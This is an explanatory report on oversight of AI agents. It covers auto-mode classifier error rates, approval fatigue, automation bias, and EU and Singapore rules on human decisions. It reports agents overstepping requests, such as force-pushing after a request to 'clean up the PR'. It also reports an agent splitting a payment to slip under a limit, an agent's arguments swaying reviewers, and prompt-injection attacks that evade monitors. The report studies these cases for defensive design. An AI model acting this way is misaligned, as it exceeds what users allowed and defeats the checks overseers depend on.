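A subagent receives its instructions from another agent, and those instructions look like a user's request to a monitor that watches only the subagent. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the task can still be compared with what the user wrote. When the results come back, the classifier checks the subagent's actions in case hostile text has hijacked the subagent.

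### Errors about consent

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. Besides the real calls and the 52 real cases of overstepping, it tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overstepping allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

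The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some harmful actions that the filter had correctly flagged. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a tool that blocked one harmless call in 12 would be tiresome to use. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code), and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the earlier history of the work. The classifier identifies the command as destructive but allows it because the request seems to cover it. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action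 as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version outweighed the benefits.

A person should have an advantage in judging whether their instructions to an agent cover a particular action. If a manager tells a payment agent to "sort out the overdue invoices", a classifier has to guess whether that includes paying them. The manager knows, and would only have to read the approval request to answer correctly.

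### The planted command

Before it made auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people read such requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 developers who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the developer approved it. Approving the command did not run it. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

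The developers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of verdicts overlapped:

| | Developer refused | Developer approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the developers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The developers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. A second check adds less than its catch rate suggests when both tend to miss the same things.

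Developers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue. However, each developer met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have approved commands more quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because most developers missed the command even early on. Even the early refusal rate is lower than the 20% that Turan's simulation assumed for a completely exhausted reviewer.

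The study counted only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often either overseer stopped harmless ones. Users reject 3% of permission requests in everyday work, which allows a rough estimate. If nearly all of those requests are harmless, people refuse a dangerous command only four or five times as often as a harmless one. The classifier blocks dangerous commands more than 200 times as often as harmless ones, assuming its false positive rate from March still holds. The estimate combines data from different settings and is somewhat unfair to the users, who also reject commands for reasons other than danger. Still, a reviewer who refused commands almost at random would produce figures close to theirs.

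Users approve the other 97% of requests, but this is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The same users reject plans far more often, so they haven't stopped reading altogether. The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer was known.

Blocks by the classifier can be misread in a similar way, because false alarms alone could explain how often they occur. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories for Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

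### How far the result carries

The study provides strong evidence that clicking through permission requests is a poor check. Three features of its design make it much weaker evidence about people who review carefully.

The developers were working in a test environment, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. People protecting their own systems might check actions more carefully. But the developers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, although they did not know that the study was about approvals.

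The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should have made them easy for both overseers to judge. But this removed the question of whether the user had consented, which the classifier judges worst and the user knows most about. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands and 17% of the real cases of overstepping in March, but the cases were too different for the lower miss rate to show that the classifier had improved.

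Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more pull requests. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small design choices to explain. But Anthropic chose to compare the classifier with ordinary clicking, not with developers who had time set aside for review and a reason to care about the outcome.

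Anthropic's advice reflects this limit. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action, and that it should not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some customers already do this. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each call by hand when his work touches live infrastructure, though nobody has published a catch rate for reviewers like him.

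For many other users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Results from real sessions were consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

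The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he objects that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, running each attack ten times per model. All 720 attempts on each model failed.

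That result came mostly from the models' own resistance to the attacks and owed little to the classifier. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. An automated reviewer made a more visible difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate was 19% with full access and about 6% with OpenAI's own review mode on. In a separate pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

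Willison also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package comes with instructions to download model files before running its tests, but the program that downloads them is malicious and copies the user's data to the attacker. A careful person would probably approve the command too, since it looks like routine preparation and nothing in its text reveals the danger. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which works however badly the overseer judges.

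### Automation bias

Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, while automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, comes from trust in the system and can affect someone reviewing their first case of the day. The planted-command study can't separate the effects of the two.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes how the bias can build up. In his experiments, people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only when following them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to check. Mitchell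 and colleagues add that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs, so the person becomes a weaker check even if they stay attentive.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments are older than today's agents, but they suggest that a person who can overrule the classifier may well make the results worse on plainly destructive commands, and could improve them on questions about what that person had asked for.

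Wrong advice from an AI can make people less accurate and more confident. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports on five experiments with 3,132 people, which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released in July 2026. Participants answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know, but the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones barely reduced the effect. Because every suggestion was wrong, the experiments don't show whether people are better off with AI overall.

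### When the agent shapes the reviewer's judgement

Whether a command is dangerous has a right answer, but an overseer also has to make judgement calls. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested whether experts still make these themselves when an agent does the work. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it. The evaluation required four choices, each between two defensible options, such as measuring the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent.

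For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent made the best honest case for its option and, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, had instructions to change its position if the data contradicted it. The analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if it had no influence.

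Even analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. Of the analysts whose agents favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of the others. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), the paper behind Anthropic's post, estimates an effect of 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned by coin flip alone correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' decisions to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

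The trial does not show that the analysts judged badly. Every option was reasonable, and following a good argument is not a mistake, as TecnoAndroid points out. The trial also covered only one task, with agents set up to take sides. Only three of the 50 analysts made serious errors of method, compared with six of 11 analysts who chose to work without AI, though Mediafax notes that the second group had less experience.

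The result matters for oversight because a check is most useful when it is independent of what it checks. Suppose a payment agent recommends treating a supplier's changed bank details as a routine update, and gives sensible reasons. If the employee who reviews the payment usually adopts the agent's reasons, the employee's approval mostly repeats the agent's judgement instead of adding a second one. Auto mode avoids this by withholding the agent's messages from the classifier, whereas a human reviewer usually sees the agent's explanation before judging the action.

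Asking reviewers whether they were influenced would not reveal the problem. After the task, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Experts were denying such influence long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The listed prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

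In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) suggests instructing the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. That would at least show the reviewer that there is a decision to make. A company could also have the employee record a view of the bank details before seeing the agent's recommendation. The 60% who switched are a reason not to expect too much from this, but the company would have a record of each switch and could look for patterns.

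Automated judges can also be swayed by someone else's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI models that judge whether an agent has completed its task. The researchers added a remark to the judge's instructions that contradicted the verdict it had reached without one. Remarks claiming expert authority and remarks from someone who had "only skimmed" the work could both change correct verdicts into wrong ones. In one set of results, Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 48% of its correct verdicts on database tasks and 40% on file tasks, but only 6% on search tasks. A stray comment from a colleague in a monitor's instructions could have the same effect. A company can remove the comment and run the monitor again, but an employee who has already read the agent's argument can't judge the action again as if they hadn't.

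### Judging without a shared standard

Faas and colleagues found that the university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations found the job repetitive, using words such as "boring" and "tedious". One tutor eventually no longer wanted to read the conversations, and as the term went on, the tutors mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings. This happened even though they found the workload manageable, could choose when and how to work, and faced neither a stream of urgent requests nor an agent arguing its case.

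Changes to the software helped a little. The tutors liked a filter that let them pick which conversations to review and a page where they could share interesting ones with each other. But tutors who use the filter to choose conversations they find stimulating no longer review a representative sample, and they may miss errors in dull ones. The study did not measure this effect.

The study recorded how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It could hardly have measured that, because nobody had settled what counted as an error. For example, it was unclear whether the assistant should give a struggling student a strong hint or hold back so that the student works it out. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The tutors realised that their feedback was inconsistent and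 asked for a common standard so that they could be fair.

Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply that standard. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team or whoever runs the assistant has to decide how the assistant should behave. Similarly, if one employee at the payments company rejects every invoice without an order number and another accepts them from familiar suppliers, the company can't calculate an error rate for either employee, or for a classifier trained on their decisions, until a manager decides who is right.

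## Which decisions should be left to a person

People can't carefully judge all 1,000 calls that the payment agents make in an hour, so someone has to choose which ones reach a person. A consequential decision is one whose effects are serious enough, or hard enough to undo, that a person should make it. Companies and regulators use several tests to identify these decisions, and the tests often give different results.

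### Five tests

- **Severity:** How much harm would a wrong decision do, and to how many people?
- **Reversibility:** Could someone undo the decision before the harm is complete, and would anyone notice in time?
- **Rights:** Does the decision affect what a person is entitled to or free to do, such as take a job or leave a police station?
- **Novelty:** Is the case unlike those on which people have tested the system?
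- **Disputed values:** Would well-informed people disagree about what a good result is?

| Decision | Severity | Reversible? | Affects rights? | Novel? | Disputed values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A €40 instant transfer to a regular supplier | Low | No | No | No | No |
| A €400,000 transfer in the 5 p.m. batch | High | Until 5 p.m. | No | No | No |
| Rejecting a job applicant | High for the applicant | Until someone else gets the job | Yes | Usually not | Often |
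| A first payment in cryptocurrency, worth €300 | Low | No | No | Yes | No |
| Choosing which suppliers to pay first when cash is short | Moderate | Partly | No | Sometimes | Yes |

A reversibility test would send the €40 transfer to a person and let the €400,000 one through, which is probably the wrong way round. Suppose one transfer in 1,000 is wrong, whatever its size. Errors would then cost the company an average of 4 cents per €40 transfer. If staff fail to notice one in 20 wrong batch payments before 5 p.m., errors would cost an average of €20 per €400,000 transfer. A two-minute review by someone who earns €30 an hour costs €1, which is more than it could save on the small transfer. For the large transfer, the review is worth it even if the reviewer catches only one error in ten.

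This calculation works because the company bears the loss and money can make up for it. It doesn't work for the job applicant, because the company loses little by rejecting one good candidate out of 200, while that candidate may lose a year's income. If the company set its thresholds by its own expected losses, it would leave nearly all rejections to software, so an effect on someone's rights has to be a separate reason for involving a person.

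When a decision depends on disputed values, a person should usually set a rule for it. When cash is short, the company could first pay the small suppliers that might otherwise go bankrupt, or the large ones that offer a discount for early payment. Nobody can determine which is better from data alone, however much they have. But a manager can choose once and let the agents apply the choice to every invoice, which takes far less time than approving payments one by one.

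Involving a person whenever a decision meets any one test would create a very long queue. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, compared with 20% to 25% for the AI model's use of text. Pan would still have a person review suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients, but not the assembly of documents. A workable rule for the payments company would weigh severity and reversibility together, as in the calculation above, and treat either rights or novelty alone as enough reason to escalate.

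### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act reserves very few decisions for people. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
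- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't specify how often anyone must use these abilities. Under its wording, an employer could let software rank 10,000 applicants without anyone reading most of the applications, as long as a trained person could notice problems and override the results.

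The EU AI Act makes one exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each independently missed 30% of false matches, both would miss only 9%. But if each also wrongly rejected 10% of true matches, at least one of them would reject 19%. The benefit shrinks if both see the same confidence score and make the same mistakes. The Act lets EU or national law waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their freedom.

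Whether Article 14 applies depends mainly on what a system is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) matches common types of agent to the rules they trigger. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, but one that checks invoices and triggers payments generally isn't, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The payment agents could therefore send €4 million to a forger without Article 14 applying, although it would cover an agent that ranked applicants for a part-time job. The European Commission has to consider how reversible a system's outcomes are before it adds new uses to the high-risk list, but companies don't have to consider this when they apply the list.

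The high-risk duties have also not started. They were due from August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene, but the human steps in only after the decision is made and only if the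 person asks.

Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision.

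*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but as practical advice rather than legal interpretation. The paper is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It gives the example of Durham police in England, who used software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge someone or offer rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. In Poland, job centre advisers could officially change the category an algorithm assigned to an unemployed person, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

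### What Singapore's texts add

Singapore has produced more detailed advice on agents, though most of it is voluntary. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers would build ways for an agent to pause and request a decision, and the companies using the agent would set the thresholds. The report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. That is reasonable for routine work, but a good record on routine work is little evidence of how an agent will handle anything else. Even if the payment agents process 3,000 ordinary invoices without an error, the company has learned almost nothing about how they would handle their first payment to a country under sanctions.

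The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves. An example of unusual behaviour is a delivery agent that chooses a route twice as long as the median. The framework counts making payments and sending messages as irreversible, so a company that applied it literally would need a person to approve every payment, even a €40 transfer. It has no trigger for decisions that involve disputed values, although a user who cares about a particular question could set a limit for it.

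In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it developed with banks and technology companies. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, but it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what such guidance will contain. In October, MAS issued guidelines on what it expects of financial institutions that use any form of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the guidelines call for stricter controls on AI that makes credit decisions or underwrites insurance. The governance requirements apply from 7 October 2027 and the requirements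 for controls from a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

The table compares what these texts specify for each of the four variables. "Open" means that the text leaves the matter to the organisation.

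| Text | Timing | Resolution | Coverage | Intervention capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use, and before anyone acts on a biometric match | Open, except for single biometric matches | Every biometric match, subject to exemptions; otherwise open | Override, reverse and stop; caseload open |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | One decision about one person | Solely automated decisions with legal or similar effects | Human intervention on request; caseload open |
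| EDPS | Mainly before an output takes effect | Mainly single outputs | Advice on sampling; the share is open | Authority, training and enough time; caseload open |
| Bengio and colleagues | Before, during and after actions | Actions, plans and batches | By risk; the share is open | Pause, redirect, stop and undo; caseload open |
| IMDA | Before sensitive actions, with live alerts | Actions and plans | Four triggers; thresholds open | Approve, reject or edit; caseload open, though reviewers' response times are tracked |
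| SAFR | Before every action | One proposed action | Software checks everything; people see a selection | Approve, reject, flag or send to a person |

The EU laws are strongest on what an overseer may do and whose interests count, but they give little guidance on which of an agent's thousands of actions a person should see. The Singapore texts address that question directly but let each organisation choose the actions.

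### Who decides what counts as consequential

According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR's disposition engine approves an action, rejects it, allows it but flags it for monitoring, or sends it to a person. Reviewers therefore see only the actions the engine sends them. If it sends them 83% of the harmful payments and approves the rest, even perfect reviewers can't stop more than 83%, and they can't tell from their queue that any are missing.

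The agent can also influence the sorting. Under SAFR, the agent can produce a record of what it proposes to do, or a gateway can intercept its calls. If the agent mislabels a transfer to a new account as a routine refund, the first arrangement could miss it. A gateway receives the actual amount and account number, though it may have less information about the purpose. The payments company could have the gateway check the facts in the agent's record before the engine uses it.

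The EDPS rejects as unfounded the common assumption that a system will at least hand over the cases it can't deal with. Software may have no mechanism for deferring to a person, and it may not stop even when it detects high uncertainty. A welfare system, for example, may process a claim with contradictory income records unless an explicit rule requires it to hand the claim to a person.

People can also lose control of a decision they formally keep. IMDA describes recruitment software from X0PA in which agents score and rank candidates, and recruiters approve the shortlist and the final choice. If 200 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the agents have in practice rejected the other 180.

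#### Fixed lists

One approach is to list in advance which actions need approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers to sort agents' actions into those that run on their own, those that notify a person and those that need approval. According to IMDA, the Chinese company Tencent lets its coding agent, CodeBuddy, read files freely but requires approval for editing them, running commands or contacting other computers. Such a list is easy to audit, and an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one.

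However, a list names types of action, and actions of the same type can be harmless or disastrous. A CodeBuddy user might permanently approve a command that downloads documentation, and a later command that begins the same way could write an unexpected file to the computer. Tencent added a monitor that can require fresh approval in such cases. This brings back a classifier, but one that can only make the list stricter. The arrangement is good in general because, when people write the list and software can only add cases to it, a software mistake can waste a reviewer's time but can't keep a listed action from reaching the reviewer.

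No list covers everything. IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default if no policy exists for it or if the person who should approve it can't be reached. If the list describes permitted actions narrowly, this sends novel cases to people without the software having to recognise them as novel. But denying an action can also do harm. For example, the payments company could end up uninsured if its insurance premium is due at midnight and nobody is available to approve the payment. Someone should approve a few such payments in advance.

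#### Thresholds

A threshold, such as requiring a person to approve every payment above €5,000, is simple to enforce and explain. It also makes the trade-off visible, because a manager who raises it to €10,000 can count the payments that a person will no longer review. The team whose work the reviews delay should not be able to change the threshold alone, because raising it would reduce those delays.

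An outside organisation can set a second threshold. In November 2026, MAS proposed a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. In a planned trial, companies would let agents decide when and where to move their funds. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that each company would set the mandate, and its bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction. If the payments company stopped escalating large transfers, its bank could still hold them. The bank knows less about the company's suppliers, but it isn't under pressure to keep the company's queue short.

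#### Random checks

Lists and thresholds can both be wrong, so the payments company should also sample the calls that nobody escalated. Suppose it reviews 300 a month and finds three that a person should have decided. That suggests a rate of 1%, or about 1,600 of the 160,000 calls the agents make each month. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the company should look for what the three calls have in common before it relies on the estimate of 1,600.

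The EDPS notes that sampling doesn't help people whose cases are not in the sample, and recommends that the sample cover different groups. Random checks can therefore correct the rules for sorting decisions, but they can't replace human judgement on a decision that a person should have made.

### One large action in many small ones

Any threshold for a single action creates an incentive to split the action into smaller ones. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split their deposits to avoid the report, which is a federal crime. An agent could do the same without a criminal motive. If it is told to pay a €12,000 invoice and the software rejects anything above €5,000, three payments of €4,000 may look like a helpful solution.

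The usual reply is to limit the total as well, as with the rule of €20,000 per supplier in 30 days, but the details matter. In the example settings in Apex Fusion's *Safety Model*, an agent that uses a cryptocurrency wallet can spend 100 units of the currency per transaction and 500 per day, and the daily total resets at midnight. The agent could make five payments of 100 units just before midnight and five just after, spending 1,000 units within a few minutes. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period would prevent this.

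The company also has to decide which payments to add together. A total for each account misses payments split across one supplier's three accounts, and a total for each supplier misses payments split across three companies with the same owner. A total for all payments catches both kinds of split, but it will also stop ordinary work on a busy day.

Another solution is to have a person approve the total before the agent starts. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The agent gains nothing by splitting payments, because the director has already approved the total. But staying under the ceiling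 would not show that the right people were paid. If base salaries total €500,000 and the margin is 5%, €25,000 could be paid wrongly without exceeding the ceiling, and so could any amount paid to one employee instead of another.

Decisions that don't involve money are harder to add up. The professor's Secretary Agent refused supervision one meeting at a time, and no limit on single refusals would have revealed the pattern. Responsibility can be split in a similar way. In the SCHUFA case, one company calculated the score and another refused the loan, so each could have denied making an automated decision about the applicant. The court avoided this by asking what had determined the outcome. A company can ask the same question about its agents. If a person would have to approve an outcome caused by one action, a person should also have to approve it when it results from 50 actions, several agents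 or two companies.

### Whether people should keep decisions that machines make better

So far, the reason for involving a person has been that software might get the decision wrong. It is less clear whether a person should decide when software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose software wrongly decides 2% of welfare claims and officials wrongly decide 5%. Leaving the decisions to officials would then mean 300 more people treated wrongly for every 10,000 claims, and anyone who defends doing so should be able to give those people a reason.

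Leaving a decision to a person does not guarantee that it will be fair. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness.

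Having a person supervise a system that makes better decisions than they do may not help much. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

One good reason to leave some decisions to people is that accuracy can only be measured when people agree on the right answer. Software may predict better than a parole board whether a prisoner will commit another crime. But whether a 20% risk justifies another two years in prison is a value judgment, and no record of past cases can show that someone judged correctly. A parole decision involves both the prediction and the value judgment, so if a system returns only "release" or "detain", its output includes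 a value judgment that nobody has discussed.

Another reason is that a decision to imprison or kill someone needs to be made by a person who can be asked to justify it. Pope Leo XIV similarly told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports that he also said giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. The need for a person who can justify the decision remains however accurate the software is.

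Which decisions should be left to a person depends on what counts as oversight. A driverless car that brakes for a child makes a life-or-death decision that no person could make in time. People can oversee it only by deciding whether such cars may drive, under what conditions, and who is accountable for a crash. For the same reason, some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and the crew decides when to turn that mode on. Few people object to either arrangement in principle. A judge has days or weeks to decide whether to send someone to prison, so lack of time doesn't justify leaving that decision to software.

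In November 2026, AI company leaders argued about transferring far more decisions to AI. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that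 governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful, and the leaders seem to disagree less on this point than the headlines suggested, since all of them say that people should stay in charge. But many completed tasks can add up to governing. Software that decides one welfare claim has completed a task, but if it decides every claim in a country for ten years, and officials no longer know how to do it, it has in effect set welfare policy without anyone voting to let it. This is the problem of split actions on a larger scale, where no single company tracks all the decisions.

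It also weakens the case for always choosing the more accurate decision-maker. A government can correct a wrong decision about one claim, but it may not be able to take back the whole task once its experienced staff have left. It could let software decide routine claims and still have officials decide some of them from start to finish, hear every appeal and set the rules. At the error rates above, if officials decided 10% of the 10,000 claims, 30 more people would be treated wrongly than if software decided them all, at least until they appealed. That may be justified if it keeps the government able to take the work back. The case for a human decision is stronger for prison sentences and the use of force against people, where an appeal may come too late, but so is the obligation to publish how often the human decision-makers are wrong.

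## How the four variables are combined in one system

Once the payments company has decided which payments need a person, it has to arrange its people and software so that each catches what the others miss. The table shows one arrangement, with its steps in order.

| Step | Who acts | Unit | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mandate | Finance manager | All the agents' work | Days, before the agents start | Grants, limits or withdraws authority |
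| 2. Hard limits | Payment software | One call, plus running totals | Milliseconds | Rejects the call or holds it for a signature |
| 3. Monitor | AI classifier | One call in context | About a second | Holds the call and raises an alarm |
| 4. Review | Employee on duty | One held payment and its history | Two minutes, plus the wait | Approves, rejects or pauses all the agents |
| 5. Audit | Employee on duty or a colleague | Single calls, chosen at random | Within the day | Reports faults and tries to recover money |
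| 6. Revision | Finance manager | A month of results | Days | Changes the mandate, the limits and the monitor |

Suppose a forger emails a €3,200 invoice in the name of a regular supplier, with a new bank account. The mandate requires a person to confirm any change of account, so the software compares the account with the one on file, finds a difference and holds the payment. The employee on duty phones the supplier and rejects the invoice. But if the forger had tricked another agent into changing the account on file a week earlier, the software would find no difference. The monitor might still flag the email because the forger presses for payment the same day. If it didn't, the company would pay the forger, and would depend on an audit to find the forgery and on the manager to stop agents from editing bank details.

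The hard limits come before the monitor because they are fast and an agent's arguments can't change them. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a similar division, in which fixed rules cover conduct that a company prohibits outright and a language model handles cases that depend on context. The paper illustrates this division with a customer-service email agent but does not test it.

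A limit works best when it applies to an effect rather than a particular tool. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs approval to email outsiders but instead sends one a meeting invitation containing the same details. At the payments company, a rule about transfers should therefore also cover refunds and credit notes. In Tallam's architecture, each agent also passes on only part of its own authority. A payment agent that has a subagent match invoices can let it read them but not pay them, so even a hijacked subagent can't send money.

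### What the mandate contains

The mandate corresponds to what *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* calls a "normative agenda", a written account of the conditions under which someone delegates work to an agent. It has four kinds of content, which the finance manager might fill in like this:

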